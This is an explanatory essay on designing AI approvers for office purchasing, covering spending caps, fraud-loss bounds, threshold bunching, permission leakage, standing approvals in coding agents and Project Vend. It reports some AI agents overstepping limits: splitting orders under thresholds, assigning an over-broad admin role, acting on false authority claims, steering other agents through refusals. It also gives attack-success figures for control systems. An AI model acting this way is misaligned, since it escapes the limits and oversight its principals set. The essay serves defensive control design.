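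The organisers would mix bad requests into ordinary work and intercept them before any order reached a supplier. Each bad request would be paired with a similar good one. For example, the same eight cartridges might go to an office with one printer in one version and ten printers in the other. Other pairs could differ only in whether the requester had valid permission, as in the work of Jing and colleagues. Specialists would judge whether each decision was right without knowing which approver had made it. The AI approvers would see each request several times, because models that Jing tested without a gate often changed their answers when a case was repeated.

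To distinguish a false approval rate of 10% from one of 5% at the usual statistical standards, such a trial would need each approver to judge about 430 bad requests. If 1% of requests were bad, each approver would have to review 43,000 requests, which would take 215 working days at 200 a day. Adding more bad requests would shorten the trial but make the controllers more watchful, so spreading the work across several companies would be better.

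The results should include both error rates, the time each decision took and which bad requests each approver missed. If the controller did best only with a light workload, the company would have to decide whether it could afford to give her one. If the supervisory agent did at least as well on both error rates as the controller did with her usual workload, the company would have good reason to let it approve small purchases. If the two AI approvers missed mostly the same requests, paying for a second model would waste money.

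## What a spending limit does and does not contain

The company would learn from such a trial how often its supervisory agent makes mistakes, but not how much a mistake can cost. That depends largely on the limits. In the purchasing example, the $500 limit on each order caps the spending from a single mistaken approval, and the $5,000 limit on each day's total caps the spending from repeated mistakes in one day.

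### Why a cap is a sensible way to delegate

Economists have a simple model of why a company might cap an agent's spending. Bengt Holmström introduced it in *On The Theory of Delegation* (1984), and Anesi and Seidmann set out the standard version in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (2011). Suppose an office needs supplies worth *x*. The company knows only that *x* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, where 1 might stand for $1,000. The agent knows *x* but prefers to spend *b* more than that. If the agent spends *y*, the company loses (*y* − *x*)², so overspending by $200 is four times as bad as overspending by $100.

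The agent doesn't have to be dishonest to have such a bias. It may simply be too generous, like the agents in Project Vend.

Now suppose the company sets a cap *c*. If the need is below *c* − *b*, the agent spends *x* + *b* and the company loses *b*². If the need is higher, the agent spends exactly *c* and the company loses (*c* − *x*)². Averaging over all possible needs gives an expected loss of

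*L*(*c*) = *b*²(*c* − *b*) + [*b*³ + (1 − *c*)³] / 3.

The slope of this function is *b*² − (1 − *c*)². It is negative when *c* is below 1 − *b* and positive above it, so the best cap is

*c* = 1 − *b*,

and the expected loss at that cap is *b*² − 4*b*³/3.

With *b* = 0.3, the best cap is 0.7, or $700, and the expected loss is 0.054. The loss would be 0.083 if the company allowed no discretion and spent $500 every time, and 0.09 if it set no cap. An agent with this much bias is therefore better than no agent only if its spending is capped. The best cap also equals the average need among the orders that reach it, which here have needs from $400 to $1,000 and average $700.

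Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, proved that no other set of permitted amounts does better in this model, as Anesi and Seidmann explain. A more biased agent should get a lower cap. Once *b* reaches 0.5, the agent's information is no longer worth the overspending, and the company should fix the amount at $500.

The result depends on needs that can take any value in the range. Anesi and Seidmann show that a menu can work better than a cap when needs come in only a few sizes. Suppose an office needs $0, $500 or $1,000 of supplies, and the agent always aims to spend $200 too much. If the company permits only those three amounts, the agent picks the right one every time. When the office needs $500, the agent aims for $700 and picks $500 because it is closer than $1,000. A cap would let it spend $700. A company might therefore do better to approve toner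 in standard packs than to let agents order any quantity up to a limit.

### One budget for several orders

A daily total can also improve ordinary decisions. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (Kleiner, 2022) studies an agent that makes several decisions at once. Suppose two offices each need between $0 and $1,000, and the company fixes their combined spending at $1,000 but lets the agent divide it. The agent would like to overfund each office by the same amount. The fixed total prevents it from giving both more, and since it favours neither office, it divides the money as the company would.

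The expected loss per order is then 1/24, or about 0.042, however large *b* is. When *b* = 0.3, the best separate caps give a higher loss of 0.054. Separate caps do better than a fixed total only when *b* is below 0.25. Kleiner finds that a fixed total is the best rule when *b* is at least 0.5. For smaller biases, the best rule is more complicated than a cap on the sum, because the rate at which the agent may trade one order against the other has to vary.

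The total is more useful when there are more orders, because high and low needs tend to cancel out. With *n* independent orders, the loss per order is roughly 1/(12*n*).

Real purchasing agents may differ from the one in the model, which knows every need before it divides the money. Office orders arrive through the day, and wasteful spending in the morning can leave nothing for an urgent order in the afternoon. The agent in the model also has the same bias towards every office. An agent that favoured one office would give it more and the other less, and a limit on total spending would not prevent that.

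### The most a supervisor can lose

The model describes an agent that overspends somewhat on things an office needs. It does not cover fraud, in which a deceived supervisory agent might approve $500 orders from a supplier that sends nothing. For fraud, the company needs to know the most it could lose before someone intervenes.

Suppose the supervisory agent normally handles 200 requests a day but could approve 200 in an hour. With a $500 limit and no daily total, it could lose $100,000 an hour, or $2.4 million in three eight-hour days. The $5,000 total changes this completely. If *D* is the daily total, *d* the number of days before someone stops the agent and *m* the number of supervisors with separate totals, the most the company can lose is

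*D* × *d* × *m*.

| Arrangement | Time until someone stops it | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| One supervisor, $500 an order, no total | One hour | $100,000 |
| One supervisor, $5,000 a day | Three days | $15,000 |
| Twenty supervisors, $5,000 a day each | Three days | $300,000 |
| Twenty supervisors sharing $5,000 a day | Three days | $15,000 |

A company can easily create the situation in the third row by accident. When it adds supervisors to handle more requests, it may copy the first one's settings, and each copy raises the total daily limit by $5,000. If all 20 run on the same model, the same deceptive request could fool them all.

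A shared daily limit of $5,000 brings the three-day loss back to $15,000, but only if the supervisors also share a record of reserved money. The limit must also cover the company's normal spending. If the 20 supervisors together usually approve $60,000 of good orders a day, a $5,000 limit would send most of those orders to the finance controller, and a $60,000 limit would allow a three-day loss of $180,000. Sharing a limit also lets one faulty supervisor use up the money the other 19 need.

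The possible loss also depends on how the software counts a day. Suppose the limit is $5,000 a day, bad approvals begin at 11 p.m. on Monday, and someone stops them 72 hours later. The approvals fall on four calendar days, so a total that resets at midnight would allow a loss of $20,000. A rolling total, which counts the previous 24 hours, would limit the loss to $15,000.

The limit on each order does not appear in the formula once there is a daily total, but it still affects how quickly someone notices bad orders. Losing $5,000 takes ten bad orders of $500 or 100 of $50. If each bad order had an independent 5% chance of being noticed, all ten would go unnoticed about 60% of the time, and all 100 less than 1% of the time.

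A company also needs to be able to suspend an AI supervisor quickly once it notices a problem. PYMNTS lists instant revocation, transaction caps and audit trails among the safeguards finance chiefs need for AI agents. A controller who spots a fraud on Monday but cannot suspend the supervisor until Wednesday could lose another two days' worth of the daily limit.

### Orders that fit just under the limit

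The purchasing agent can get the $800 desk past a $500 limit by ordering the top and the legs separately at $400 each. It might split the order simply because smaller orders go through faster, without intending to deceive, just as Assembled's engineers split large code changes.

Public procurement offers much better evidence on how people respond to a threshold. In July 2006, a Czech reform let officials use a simplified procedure for contracts that they themselves estimated to be worth less than a set amount. Under this procedure, they could choose which firms to invite to bid, as long as they invited at least five.

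Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, found that contracts bunched just below newly introduced thresholds, especially in construction and services. Among the manipulated contracts, the winner was three times as likely to be an anonymous firm, one that could hide its owners.

*Manipulation and Active Waste in Public Procurement* (Palguta and Pertold, 2015), a draft of the study, gives more detail, though the published figures may differ. It covers more than 45,000 procurements from 2005 to 2010, worth about $52 billion. Palguta and Pertold grouped them by value into bins 250,000 Czech crowns (about $12,500) wide and estimated how many would fall into the three bins below each threshold if the threshold did not exist. For construction, those bins held 581 more contracts than estimated, an excess of 9.35 times the number expected in an average bin. The corresponding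 ratios were 3.03 for services and 2.00 for goods.

Round numbers could produce bunching without manipulation, so Palguta and Pertold also compared the same slices before and after the reform. The number of contracts in the slice just below the threshold rose by 156% for construction, 113% for goods and 182% for services. Between 2007 and 2010 the construction bunching stayed at the legal threshold even though prices changed, which makes it unlikely that the government just happened to need many projects of that size. Palguta and Pertold estimate that officials manipulated about 11% of the contracts that went through the simplified procedure.

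Their data show officials adjusting the expected value of a contract, not dividing one purchase into several. Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025), in *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*, separate the two practices in Colombia and find both. A policy gate needs a different check for each. It can catch a desk purchase split into several orders by adding up the related orders, but if an agent persuades the supplier to write $499 on the first invoice and collect the other $301 as a delivery fee, the gate has to compare the order with the final charge.

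Bunching often goes with higher prices. *Bunching below thresholds to manipulate public procurement* (2019), a study of the European Union, found that contracts below the thresholds cost 18% to 28% more on average when the authority had an elevated probability of bunching. This doesn't prove that the bunching raised the prices, since a badly run authority might both bunch contracts and overpay.

Strict thresholds can also do harm. In *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement*, Carril (2021) used a change in the threshold for US federal contracts and found that the extra scrutiny above it distorted the size of some contracts and discouraged other purchases. In Italy, officials who kept works below a threshold attracted fewer bidders, but the works finished sooner, with shorter delays and smaller cost overruns. The Italian researchers note in a VoxEU column that Italy regulates procurement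 more strictly than most countries, so getting round the rules may improve quality as well as create opportunities for abuse.

A cluster of orders at $490 is therefore a reason for the controller to investigate, but not proof of fraud. The limit may be too low for what offices now need, or the agents may be splitting orders. To tell which, she can look for several orders from the same office for parts of the same thing. She can also make splitting harder by having the gate apply the $500 limit to the weekly total of related orders. An agent could still spread the parts across suppliers, so the gate should group orders by office and purpose as well as by supplier.

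These studies observed people, who may have had friends to reward or paperwork to avoid. An AI agent has neither motive, but if its training rewards finished tasks, it may favor an order that avoids a two-day wait for the controller. The company can test for this with the Czech method by comparing the distribution of order sizes before and after it introduces or moves a limit.

### What the price of an order leaves out

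Even a perfectly enforced limit on total spending restricts only the money the supervisory agent can spend. Many commitments a company makes cost little or nothing at first.

Suppose a purchasing agent subscribes to a scheduling service at $40 a month. The first payment is well within the $500 limit, but a three-year contract commits the company to $1,440. The gate can catch this by comparing the whole commitment with the limit. A clause that renews the contract automatically or forbids the company to use a competitor is harder to price. Thoughtworks lists exclusivity, renewal obligations, access to data, switching costs and dependence on a supplier among the commitments that spending figures alone do not show.

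A spending limit doesn't stop an agent from sending data outside the company when doing so is free. For example, a translation service might offer a free trial and ask the agent to upload sample documents. If the agent uploads customers' contracts, the company may have broken its promises to those customers, but the order adds $0 to the daily total, so the limit doesn't block it. A request to change the approval rules can also cost nothing, so the limit might not stop that either.

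Dependence on a supplier builds up over many orders. Ten sensible $300 purchases might all come from one supplier because it is usually a little cheaper. When that supplier later raises its prices, the company may find that its printers accept only that supplier's cartridges. Thoughtworks argues that companies therefore have to examine how purchases accumulate, as well as each payment. A company could check for this risk by sending the controller any order that would raise one supplier's share of the month's spending above, say, 40%. But that percentage would not measure how hard it would be to switch suppliers.

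Harmless steps can also add up to a harmful result. For example, one agent buys a mailing service for $50, another exports a list of customers for a sales report, and a third sends the list through the service. A supervisory agent that sees the requests one at a time might reasonably approve all three. To stop this, something has to keep a record of what the agents have already done and compare each new request with it.

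### Carrying budgets and earlier actions forward

*Bounded Agents* proposes such a record for a session, which is one run of a task. Software outside the model keeps the record up to date and checks each proposed action against it. The record has six ceilings, none of which is a sum of money: how far agents may pass the task on to others, how much damage they could do in total, how many irreversible actions they may take, how sensitive the data may be, how far they may combine different areas of work, and how much computing they may use.

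To add up potential damage, the design gives each resource a score between 0 and 1:

damage score = 0.4 × reach + 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × sensitivity.

In its examples, an entry in one person's calendar scores 0.14, a customer's personal record 0.72, an email to an outsider 0.78 and a live company database 0.88. If a session's limit were 1.5, an agent could use one customer record and send one outside email, but could then take no further action with a positive score. Agents that receive part of the task inherit the session's running total, so delegating work does not reset it.

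These scores make it possible to add up actions that have no price, but only by treating very different harms as interchangeable. Seven calendar entries together score 0.98, more than the live database, though a company would rarely consider seven mistaken meetings worse than losing its database. *Bounded Agents* suggests deriving the scores from companies' existing risk assessments, but each score would still combine several kinds of harm into one number.

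The record of earlier actions addresses combinations more directly, because the system can check it for forbidden pairs, such as reading customer data and then sending messages outside. The system can also ban longer sequences, such as reading a confidential file, copying it into a new one and sending the copy. In the areas *Bounded Agents* tested, three to nine forbidden pairs and up to eight longer sequences were enough.

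The list has to be complete, though. The full list stopped all 544 simulated attempts to steal data, but 39.9% succeeded when a single pair was missing. The list also did little to stop attacks that needed only one harmful action, and 60.4% of 510 such attacks still succeeded. For a purchasing agent, such an attack could be one fraudulent order to a permitted supplier.

A separate test simulated an attacker with complete control of the model by inserting a harmful action after the agent's first legitimate one. In the banking tasks, the system reduced the success rate of attempts to send money to the attacker from 75% to zero, and of attempts to alter a scheduled payment from 87.5% to 12.5%. Some of the alterations still worked because the user's real task also required changing a payment, and the system did not check the details of the change.

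This protection made the agent less useful. The test covered 949 combinations of a task and an attack, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent. When the system refused everything that needed approval, the agent completed 13.9 percentage points fewer of the users' tasks. When a simulated person could approve some of those actions, the loss was 8.6 points. The cost varied a good deal between kinds of work:

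| Tasks | Without the system | No approvals available | Simulated approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 96.2% | 81.5% | 86.7% |
| Banking | 68.8% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| Travel | 59.8% | 55.7% | 60.0% |
| Workplace messaging | 73.0% | 56.5% | 60.0% |

The agent lost almost nothing in the travel tasks but at least ten points in the banking tasks, even with approvals. A company that approves office supplies might accept a loss like the one in banking for sessions that handle customer data, but not for toner orders, where the harm is smaller and the cap on total spending already limits it.

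The evidence comes from artificial tasks and a single author who tested his own system. The design also has a gap, because the account ends with the session. In one of the author's tests, an agent read data in one session and sent it out in another, and the system allowed both steps. Office purchasing runs for months, so a company would need an account that persists between sessions. The company would also have to decide when an earlier action stops counting. If reading one customer file in January blocked all outside email until December, employees would soon demand exceptions.

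### How a company could choose its limits

For ordinary orders, the right limit depends on what the controller's attention costs and how much better her decisions are. Suppose reviewing an order takes $5 of her time, and the supervisory agent wastes 1% more of an order's value than she would. Her review is worth the cost only for orders above

$5 / 0.01 = $500.

The limit should be $125 if the agent wastes an extra 4%, or $2,000 if it wastes only 0.25%. This calculation assumes that the percentage is the same for small and large orders, which the company would have to check. The company also has to measure the controller at her usual workload.

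The company should set the daily total by dividing the largest loss it could accept by the number of days it takes to notice a fraud. If it could accept a loss of $6,000 and takes three days, the total should be $2,000. Cutting the detection time to one day would allow $6,000 a day for the same maximum loss. The company can estimate its detection time by planting fake bad orders, as in the trial of approvers, and recording how long it takes someone to notice. If the resulting total is too low for normal business, the company has to detect problems faster, accept a larger loss or send more orders to the controller.

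A new company has no order history from which to estimate its needs. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) and *Random Cap* (2026) study how to delegate when the boss doesn't know how likely different needs are, and both find rules that can set the cap at random. *Random Cap* calls its result a benchmark because it assumes that the agent's bias is the same for every need. An AI approver that is careful with toner but careless with software would not meet that assumption. Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, considers a boss who doesn't know how biased an agent is. If large mistakes are sufficiently worse for the boss than small ones, the best policy is to give every agent the same cap. This supports giving a new supervisory agent the same limit as the others until the company has measured the agent's errors.

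A trial could then replace these assumptions with measurements. The company could randomly assign its offices limits of $250, $500 or $1,000 for several months, keeping the overall total the same. It would compare the groups on wasted spending, delays to good orders, abandoned purchases and the controller's time. Specialists would have to judge a sample of orders from each group, since the size of an order doesn't show whether the office needed it.

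The trial would also show how the agents respond to the limits. If orders cluster just below $250 in one group and just below $1,000 in another, the limits are causing the clustering. Some of the apparently small orders would then be pieces of large ones, so the company should rerun the comparison with the gate adding related orders together before it raises any limit.

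## Keeping the approver from changing the rules

A purchasing agent might ask to add a stationery firm to the list of permitted suppliers. The request costs $0, so no spending limit would block it, and a company that ranked requests only by price would treat it as the least important. But approving it would let every purchasing agent order from that firm from then on.

In the purchasing example, only the finance controller may change the list. Even if the supervisory agent's screen has no "edit policy" button, there are other ways to change a rule. The supervisory agent might approve an edit that a purchasing agent then makes. Someone might change the information a rule relies on. For example, if the gate compares toner orders with the number of printers in each office, raising the recorded number from one to ten relaxes the rule without editing it. The software might also treat one approval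 as permission for every similar request.

One way to recognise a rule change is to check how an approval affects later requests. Approving $320 of toner uses up part of the daily total, so it can only make later orders harder to approve. Approving a new supplier makes some later orders easier to approve, so it changes the rules even if it was submitted as a purchase request. The test has exceptions because purchases also change facts. For example, an office that buys a second printer needs more toner. The company can handle this by updating the printer count only from delivery records that no agent can edit.

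### How a permission can leak

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) defines this problem precisely by describing a computer system as a table. Each row is a person or program, each column is something it might act on, and each cell lists rights, such as the right to read or edit a file. Only a fixed set of commands can change the table. A command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or deletes rights, or creates or removes rows and columns. A right leaks if a command can add it to a cell that did not already contain it.

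Suppose the company keeps its supplier list in a shared folder, and anyone with full access to the folder can edit the list. The supervisory agent cannot edit the list, but it may approve requests that cost nothing, including requests for folder access. A purchasing agent asks for full access to read a catalogue, and the supervisory agent approves. The purchasing agent can now edit the supplier list, although nobody decided that it should.

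Leaks are not always bad, since the controller may want to give a colleague the right to edit the list. A check that includes the controller will always report that this right can leak. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest removing trusted people from the table first, so that the check shows what everyone else could do without their help. They also count a right as leaked even if the system deletes it immediately afterwards. This makes sense for the supplier list, since an agent that can edit it for one minute can add a supplier.

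Their main result is that the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can correctly determine, for every system of this kind, whether a given right can leak. This is because commands that create new rows and pass rights between them can imitate any computer program, and no general method can predict whether an arbitrary program will ever reach a particular step. Even for some single systems, no program gives the right answer for every possible starting table.

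The company may still be able to check its own purchasing system. Harrison and colleagues stress that designers can check individual systems or restricted classes of them, and they give a method for systems in which each command makes a single change to the table. They call such systems "not terribly realistic", since even creating a file and recording its owner takes two changes. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found an error in the proof about how hard this check can be, and presented a corrected one. *Foundational Results*, a chapter of a computer security textbook, describes a more encouraging result. In the same year as Harrison and colleagues' paper, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system in which the time needed for the check grows only in proportion to the system's size.

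Fixing the number of agents and files makes the problem decidable, but the check may still take far too long. Five agents, ten files and four kinds of right give 200 permissions and about 10⁶⁰ combinations of them. Harrison and colleagues show that even when no command can create agents or files, the worst-case time probably grows exponentially with the size of the system.

The company can avoid this by accepting some false alarms. Its software would start with the current permissions and repeatedly add every permission that any available command could add, never removing one, until nothing changed. This takes at most 200 additions in the example. Commands in this model check only whether permissions are present, so keeping a permission that should have been removed can only make more commands available. The check might report a leak that could never happen, but it would not miss an agent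 that could gain permission to edit the supplier list. The method needs a fixed list of agents, so it fails if agents can create other agents.

The check also depends on the company being able to trust whoever it removes from the table. If the controller signs every change that the supervisory agent suggests, the agent can easily change the supplier list through the controller, and the check will not detect this.

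### Roles that can change other roles

Large organisations cannot send every change of permissions to one person. *The ARBAC97 Model for Role-Based Administration of Roles* (Sandhu, Bhamidipati and Munawer, 1999) proposes a way to share this work without giving up control of the overall policy. Users get permissions through ordinary roles such as engineer or project lead, and users in separate administrative roles can change who holds the ordinary ones. The paper defines a user as "a human being or an autonomous agent", so the model can already include AI agents.

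Each rule for assigning roles specifies who may make the assignment, what condition the user must already meet, and which roles the user may receive. For example, the security officer for one project can enrol someone as an engineer on that project only if the person already belongs to the engineering department. The same officer cannot appoint the project lead. A company with purchasing agents could let a procurement administrator enrol an agent as an office buyer once it has passed the company's tests, but not as a supervisor. The supervisory agent would hold no administrative role.

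Somebody also has to control the administrative roles. Sandhu and colleagues consider adding a second level of administrators to manage the first, then a third, and so on, but regard this as unnecessary. They put the chief security officer in control of all the administrative roles. The finance controller has that position in the purchasing example, so here too the chain of control ends with a person who has to be trusted.

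The model can also enforce separation of duties by forbidding one person to hold two particular roles, such as purchasing manager and accounts payable manager. Once the senior officer has set this rule, junior administrators can assign people to roles without accidentally breaking it. A company could likewise forbid any account that approves purchases from holding an administrative role. However, the software compares accounts, so it treats two accounts that run the same AI model on the same instructions as different users.

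The meaning of such a rule can change without anyone editing it. To save work, an administrator can write one rule for a whole range of roles, such as every role between department engineer and director. When the company starts a new project, the project's roles fall within the range automatically. But Sandhu and colleagues warn that changes to the hierarchy can make a range drastically different from what its author meant. A supervisory agent that approved a harmless-looking update to the organisation chart might therefore widen someone's powers.

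### Permission and power

Suppose the company freezes its supplier list every December, and the controller adds a supplier anyway. She has no permission, but the change takes effect because she has the power to make it. A newly hired controller might have permission to edit the list but no working login.

Philosophers and legal theorists have long separated these two ideas. Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot developed a formal account of power in 1996. *Allowed, or enabled, that is the question* describes their account as treating power as a "counts as" relation, in which certain behaviour by certain people counts as something else within an institution. In the purchasing example, a visitor's signature on a form does not change the supplier list, but the controller's signature counts as a change to it, whether or not she ought to have signed.

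According to the same paper, computer systems generally treat permission to do something as the same as the power to do it. That works as long as the software blocks everything it has not permitted. It stops working when a company gives an AI agent a login that can edit the supplier list but tells the agent not to edit it. The instruction removes the permission but leaves the power, as the code freeze did in the Replit case. To keep a supervisory agent from making rules, the company has to remove the power as well.

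The power to use something is also distinct from the power to let others use it. In *Constrained Delegation*, Bandmann, Dam and Sadighi Firozabadi start with the example of an organisation that hires a contractor to manage access to its sensitive documents. The contractor should be able to give the organisation's members access to the documents but not read them itself.

Their solution restricts the whole chain through which a right can pass. The organisation might require the chain to start with one particular team at the contractor, continue through any number of the contractor's staff and end with a member of the organisation. If nobody belongs to both the contractor and the organisation, none of the contractor's staff can use this authority to gain access. Anyone who passes the authority on can narrow these conditions but not widen them. A central server checks every step.

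A company could use the same method to let one agent vet new suppliers for the purchasing agents without being able to buy from them. This would stop the vetting agent from approving a fraudulent firm and then placing the orders itself. The agent could still approve the firm and rely on a purchasing agent to order from it, since the company allowed each of those steps. The method also depends on reliable group membership. Bandmann and colleagues contrast their design with a system that ties authority to cryptographic keys, where anyone who can pass on a right can create another key and give the right to themselves. An AI agent with two accounts could similarly use one to give rights to the other.

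### When one approval becomes a standing rule

Users of coding agents frequently make new rules, often to avoid another prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a standing rule for shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which it considers essentially equivalent. Almost everyone who wrote a rule gave the agent nearly unrestricted shell access if these are percentages of all active users, or about half did if they are percentages of users with rules.

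The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. Some people also create rules with a single click. Anthropic says 62% of users had either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, although it does not say how many did each. Clicking "don't ask again" approves the current request and also changes how the software treats later ones, so the user sets policy while trying to do something else.

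A supervisory agent should have no button that turns a single approval into a standing one. Suppose it approves a $60 order from an unlisted supplier because an office urgently needs a part. If the software then records the supplier as approved, the agent has changed the list. The same thing could happen less visibly if the company gave the agent a record of its past decisions to help it stay consistent. One mistaken approval would then become a precedent for the next, and the change would not appear in any file of rules. Giving the agent only examples that the controller has checked would reduce this risk, though checking them would take some of her time.

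Auto mode suspends the broadest standing rules but leaves them in the settings file, so they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. A user who switches just to send code to an outside destination, which auto mode is designed never to approve, could therefore let the agent run any Python program without review until they switch back. Deleting the rules would be safer, but users would have to rewrite any they still needed.

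A user's override in Codex covers only one retry of the refused action. According to OpenAI, Codex lists up to ten recent refusals in each conversation, and the user picks which one to override. This is slower than "don't ask again", but it limits a mistaken override to a single action.

### Whose policy prevails

When several people can write policies, the system needs an order of precedence. A company that uses Codex can replace part of the AI reviewer's default policy through centrally managed settings. An employee can also write a policy in a settings file on their own computer, but the company's settings take precedence. This protects the company against a careless employee and against an agent that edits the employee's file. If the company hasn't set a policy, the employee's applies, and keeping agents away from that file becomes much more important.

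The AI supervisor still has to interpret whichever text takes precedence, and its reading of a vague policy can amount to a rule. If the policy permits "ordinary office supplies" and the supervisor always counts headphones as ordinary, the company in effect has a rule allowing headphones, though nobody wrote one. Some of this is unavoidable, but the controller can limit it by reading a sample of decisions and writing an explicit rule where she disagrees.

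Anthropic lets administrators add actions that auto mode must never allow, even at a user's request. But neither auto mode nor Codex keeps agents out of rule-making entirely. Codex saves transcripts of its reviews, and OpenAI suggests that users can ask Codex to analyse them before changing their policy or permissions. This is a sensible way to find rules that cause needless prompts, but it also lets the agent help decide which of its own restrictions to relax. The user still makes the change, though her review adds little if she accepts the agent's list without checking it. Assembled plans to feed recurring failures back into its approver's policy automatically, which would remove even the user's review unless a person approves each revision.

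A request for permissions can also look like routine work. In one incident inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information. Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the company's cloud account, and auto mode blocked it because the role went far beyond the request. This is a success reported by the company that makes the product, so it doesn't show how often auto mode fails. Under the purchasing example's rules, the request would never have reached an AI approver, because only the controller can grant permissions.

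### Disputed authority in Project Vend

Most of these safeguards assume that everyone agrees on who is in charge. In Project Vend, a shop that Anthropic and Andon Labs ran with AI agents, employees confused the agents about this during a vote Anthropic held to name the shop's new AI chief executive. An employee convinced Claudius, the shopkeeping agent, that a whole part of the company had voted for one name, without offering any evidence. After a further suggestion, Claudius seemed to confuse naming the chief executive with choosing one, and announced that an employee had been elected to the job. The people overseeing the project had to step in and give control to Seymour Cash, the agent they had already chosen.

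Claudius also tried to use authority it did not have. After an employee reported thefts from the shop's fridge, it offered to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When another employee pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone, it said the job would need the chief executive's approval anyway. Referring a decision upwards is useful only if the agent knows who has the power to make it.

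Cash both wrote rules and approved requests. In one message it told Claudius that all financial decisions needed the chief executive's approval and that no price could have a margin below 50%. Yet it approved most requests for leniency. A rule that exists only in a message depends on both agents continuing to follow it, and Cash could make exceptions to this one at any time.

Anthropic later let Wall Street Journal reporters test both the original shop and the version with a chief executive. The reporters found several ways to get free items. Anthropic does not say whether any of these involved a dispute over who was in charge, so the test is better evidence of the agents' general gullibility than of this weakness.

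In all these cases the employees were trying to find faults, and some were just having fun. The agents had no special defences against manipulation, so a system built to resist it might do much better. One protection did not depend on the agents' judgement. Claudius had no access to a payment interface, so it had to ask a person before it bought anything, no matter who it believed its boss was.

The purchasing agents should not be able to appoint a new controller, just as Claudius could not pay a supplier. If someone messages the supervisory agent claiming that the controller has left and that the sender now decides on suppliers, the agent may well believe it. The supplier list will stay the same as long as the software accepts changes only from an account authorized to make them. But the agent could still act on the false claim within its own limits, for instance by approving $500 orders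 that the supposed new controller recommends.

### Conditions for a sound design

A company can turn these problems into conditions that it can test:

| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| The gate looks at what a request would change before it looks at the price, and sends any change to rules, lists, permissions or the data behind them to the controller | File free requests of each kind, some of them hidden in ordinary orders, and count how many reach the supervisory agent |
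| No sequence of allowed commands gives an agent the right to edit these things | Remove the controller from the table of permissions and add every right that the remaining commands could add |
| An approval covers one action and then expires | Repeat an approved request and see whether the system reviews it again |
| A local policy cannot loosen the company's policy | Write a local rule that conflicts with the company's, then restart the software and switch modes |
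| Authority changes hands only through the permission system | Tell the agents that someone else is in charge, then look for changed permissions and for decisions based on the claim |
| The controller sees what a new rule would do before she accepts it | Mix overly broad rules into her queue and count how many she accepts |

Ordinary software can meet most of these conditions, and the company can test it on a copy of the system without buying anything. It should repeat the tests whenever it adds a tool, because each new tool may add a command that can pass on rights. Results for the agents and the controller are less certain. Even if the supervisory agent ignores all 300 false claims of authority in a test, its true failure rate for similar claims could plausibly be as high as 1%, and someone who wants to deceive it will try a different kind of claim.

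To judge a proposed rule, the controller needs to know how much it would let through. The system could run last month's requests under the new rule and show her the difference. For example, adding one stationery firm might have let through 11 more orders worth $900, while allowing every firm that sells office goods might have let through 160 more. This comparison doesn't cover firms that nobody has tried to order from, such as a newly created fraudulent supplier. The screen should therefore also show the most the company could spend with the supplier before anyone checked again, which is $5,000 a day in the purchasing example.

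These conditions take up the controller's time. If the agents ask for six new suppliers a week and she spends 20 minutes on each, vetting takes two hours of her week. Many offices need only one item from an unlisted supplier, so the company could let the supervisory agent approve a single order of up to $100 without adding the supplier to the list. A weekly limit of, say, $300 for all such orders across all offices would keep these exceptions from replacing the list. The controller would then have to vet only the suppliers that the offices expect to use again.

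Even the power to suspend a supplier for a day, which only tightens the rules, needs a limit. An agent that suspended nine of ten suppliers would send all the company's business to the tenth, so the company might allow only one suspension at a time.

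## Keeping the approver from controlling other agents

A supervisory agent that cannot change the rules could still end up controlling the purchasing agents by giving them commands. A veto blocks one proposal and leaves the purchasing agent free to make another. If the supervisory agent refuses an order for eight toner cartridges, the purchasing agent might request four, try another brand or drop the request. But if the supervisory agent replies "order two from Harlow Paper" and the purchasing agent complies, the supervisory agent is approving a purchase it chose itself.

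### How a veto turns into a command

An approver usually gives a reason when it refuses a request, and that reason can contain an instruction. If the approver writes "refused, buy two from Harlow Paper" instead of "too many cartridges for one printer", it is telling the purchasing agent what to buy. A language model may follow an instruction it reads even if the sender had no permission to give it.

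*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes software for running groups of agents in which a reviewer can suggest an alternative but cannot impose it. When an agent wants to do something that the system can neither undo nor confine in advance, the reviewer, a second model with no tools of its own, judges whether the request is safe and may suggest a safer way to do the same work. The agent can keep its request, switch to another method or withdraw. If it keeps a request that the reviewer considers unsafe, it sends a defence, and a person settles any remaining disagreement.

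Eisenach and colleagues tested this on 37 computing tasks. Agents switched to a suggested alternative in about 6% of reviewed requests and withdrew another 2%, while 2.4% ended in a disagreement for a person to settle. The reviewer initially judged about a third of requests unsafe, but about nine in ten second rounds ended with a verdict of safe. The reviewer did not control the agents, but the figures don't show whether the agents supplied missing facts or talked it out of sound objections.

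An approver can also steer another agent's choices by repeatedly refusing its proposals. Suppose five permitted suppliers sell suitable desk lamps, and the supervisory agent refuses every order except those from the supplier it prefers. The purchasing agent will eventually try that supplier. The company can limit this by sending the next proposal to the finance controller after two refusals for the same need. The supervisory agent could then rule out at most two suppliers before a person reviewed a proposal.

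The purchasing agent can continue its other work if only the lamp order goes to the controller. Codex instead interrupts the working agent after three refusals in a row, so a reviewer can stop an agent just by refusing.

An approver that controls what the other agents know can direct them without refusing any of their requests. If the supervisory agent writes the daily stock summary and wrongly reports that there is no paper in stock, every purchasing agent will request paper, and the supervisory agent can then approve the orders. The purchasing agents should therefore read the stock count from its original source.

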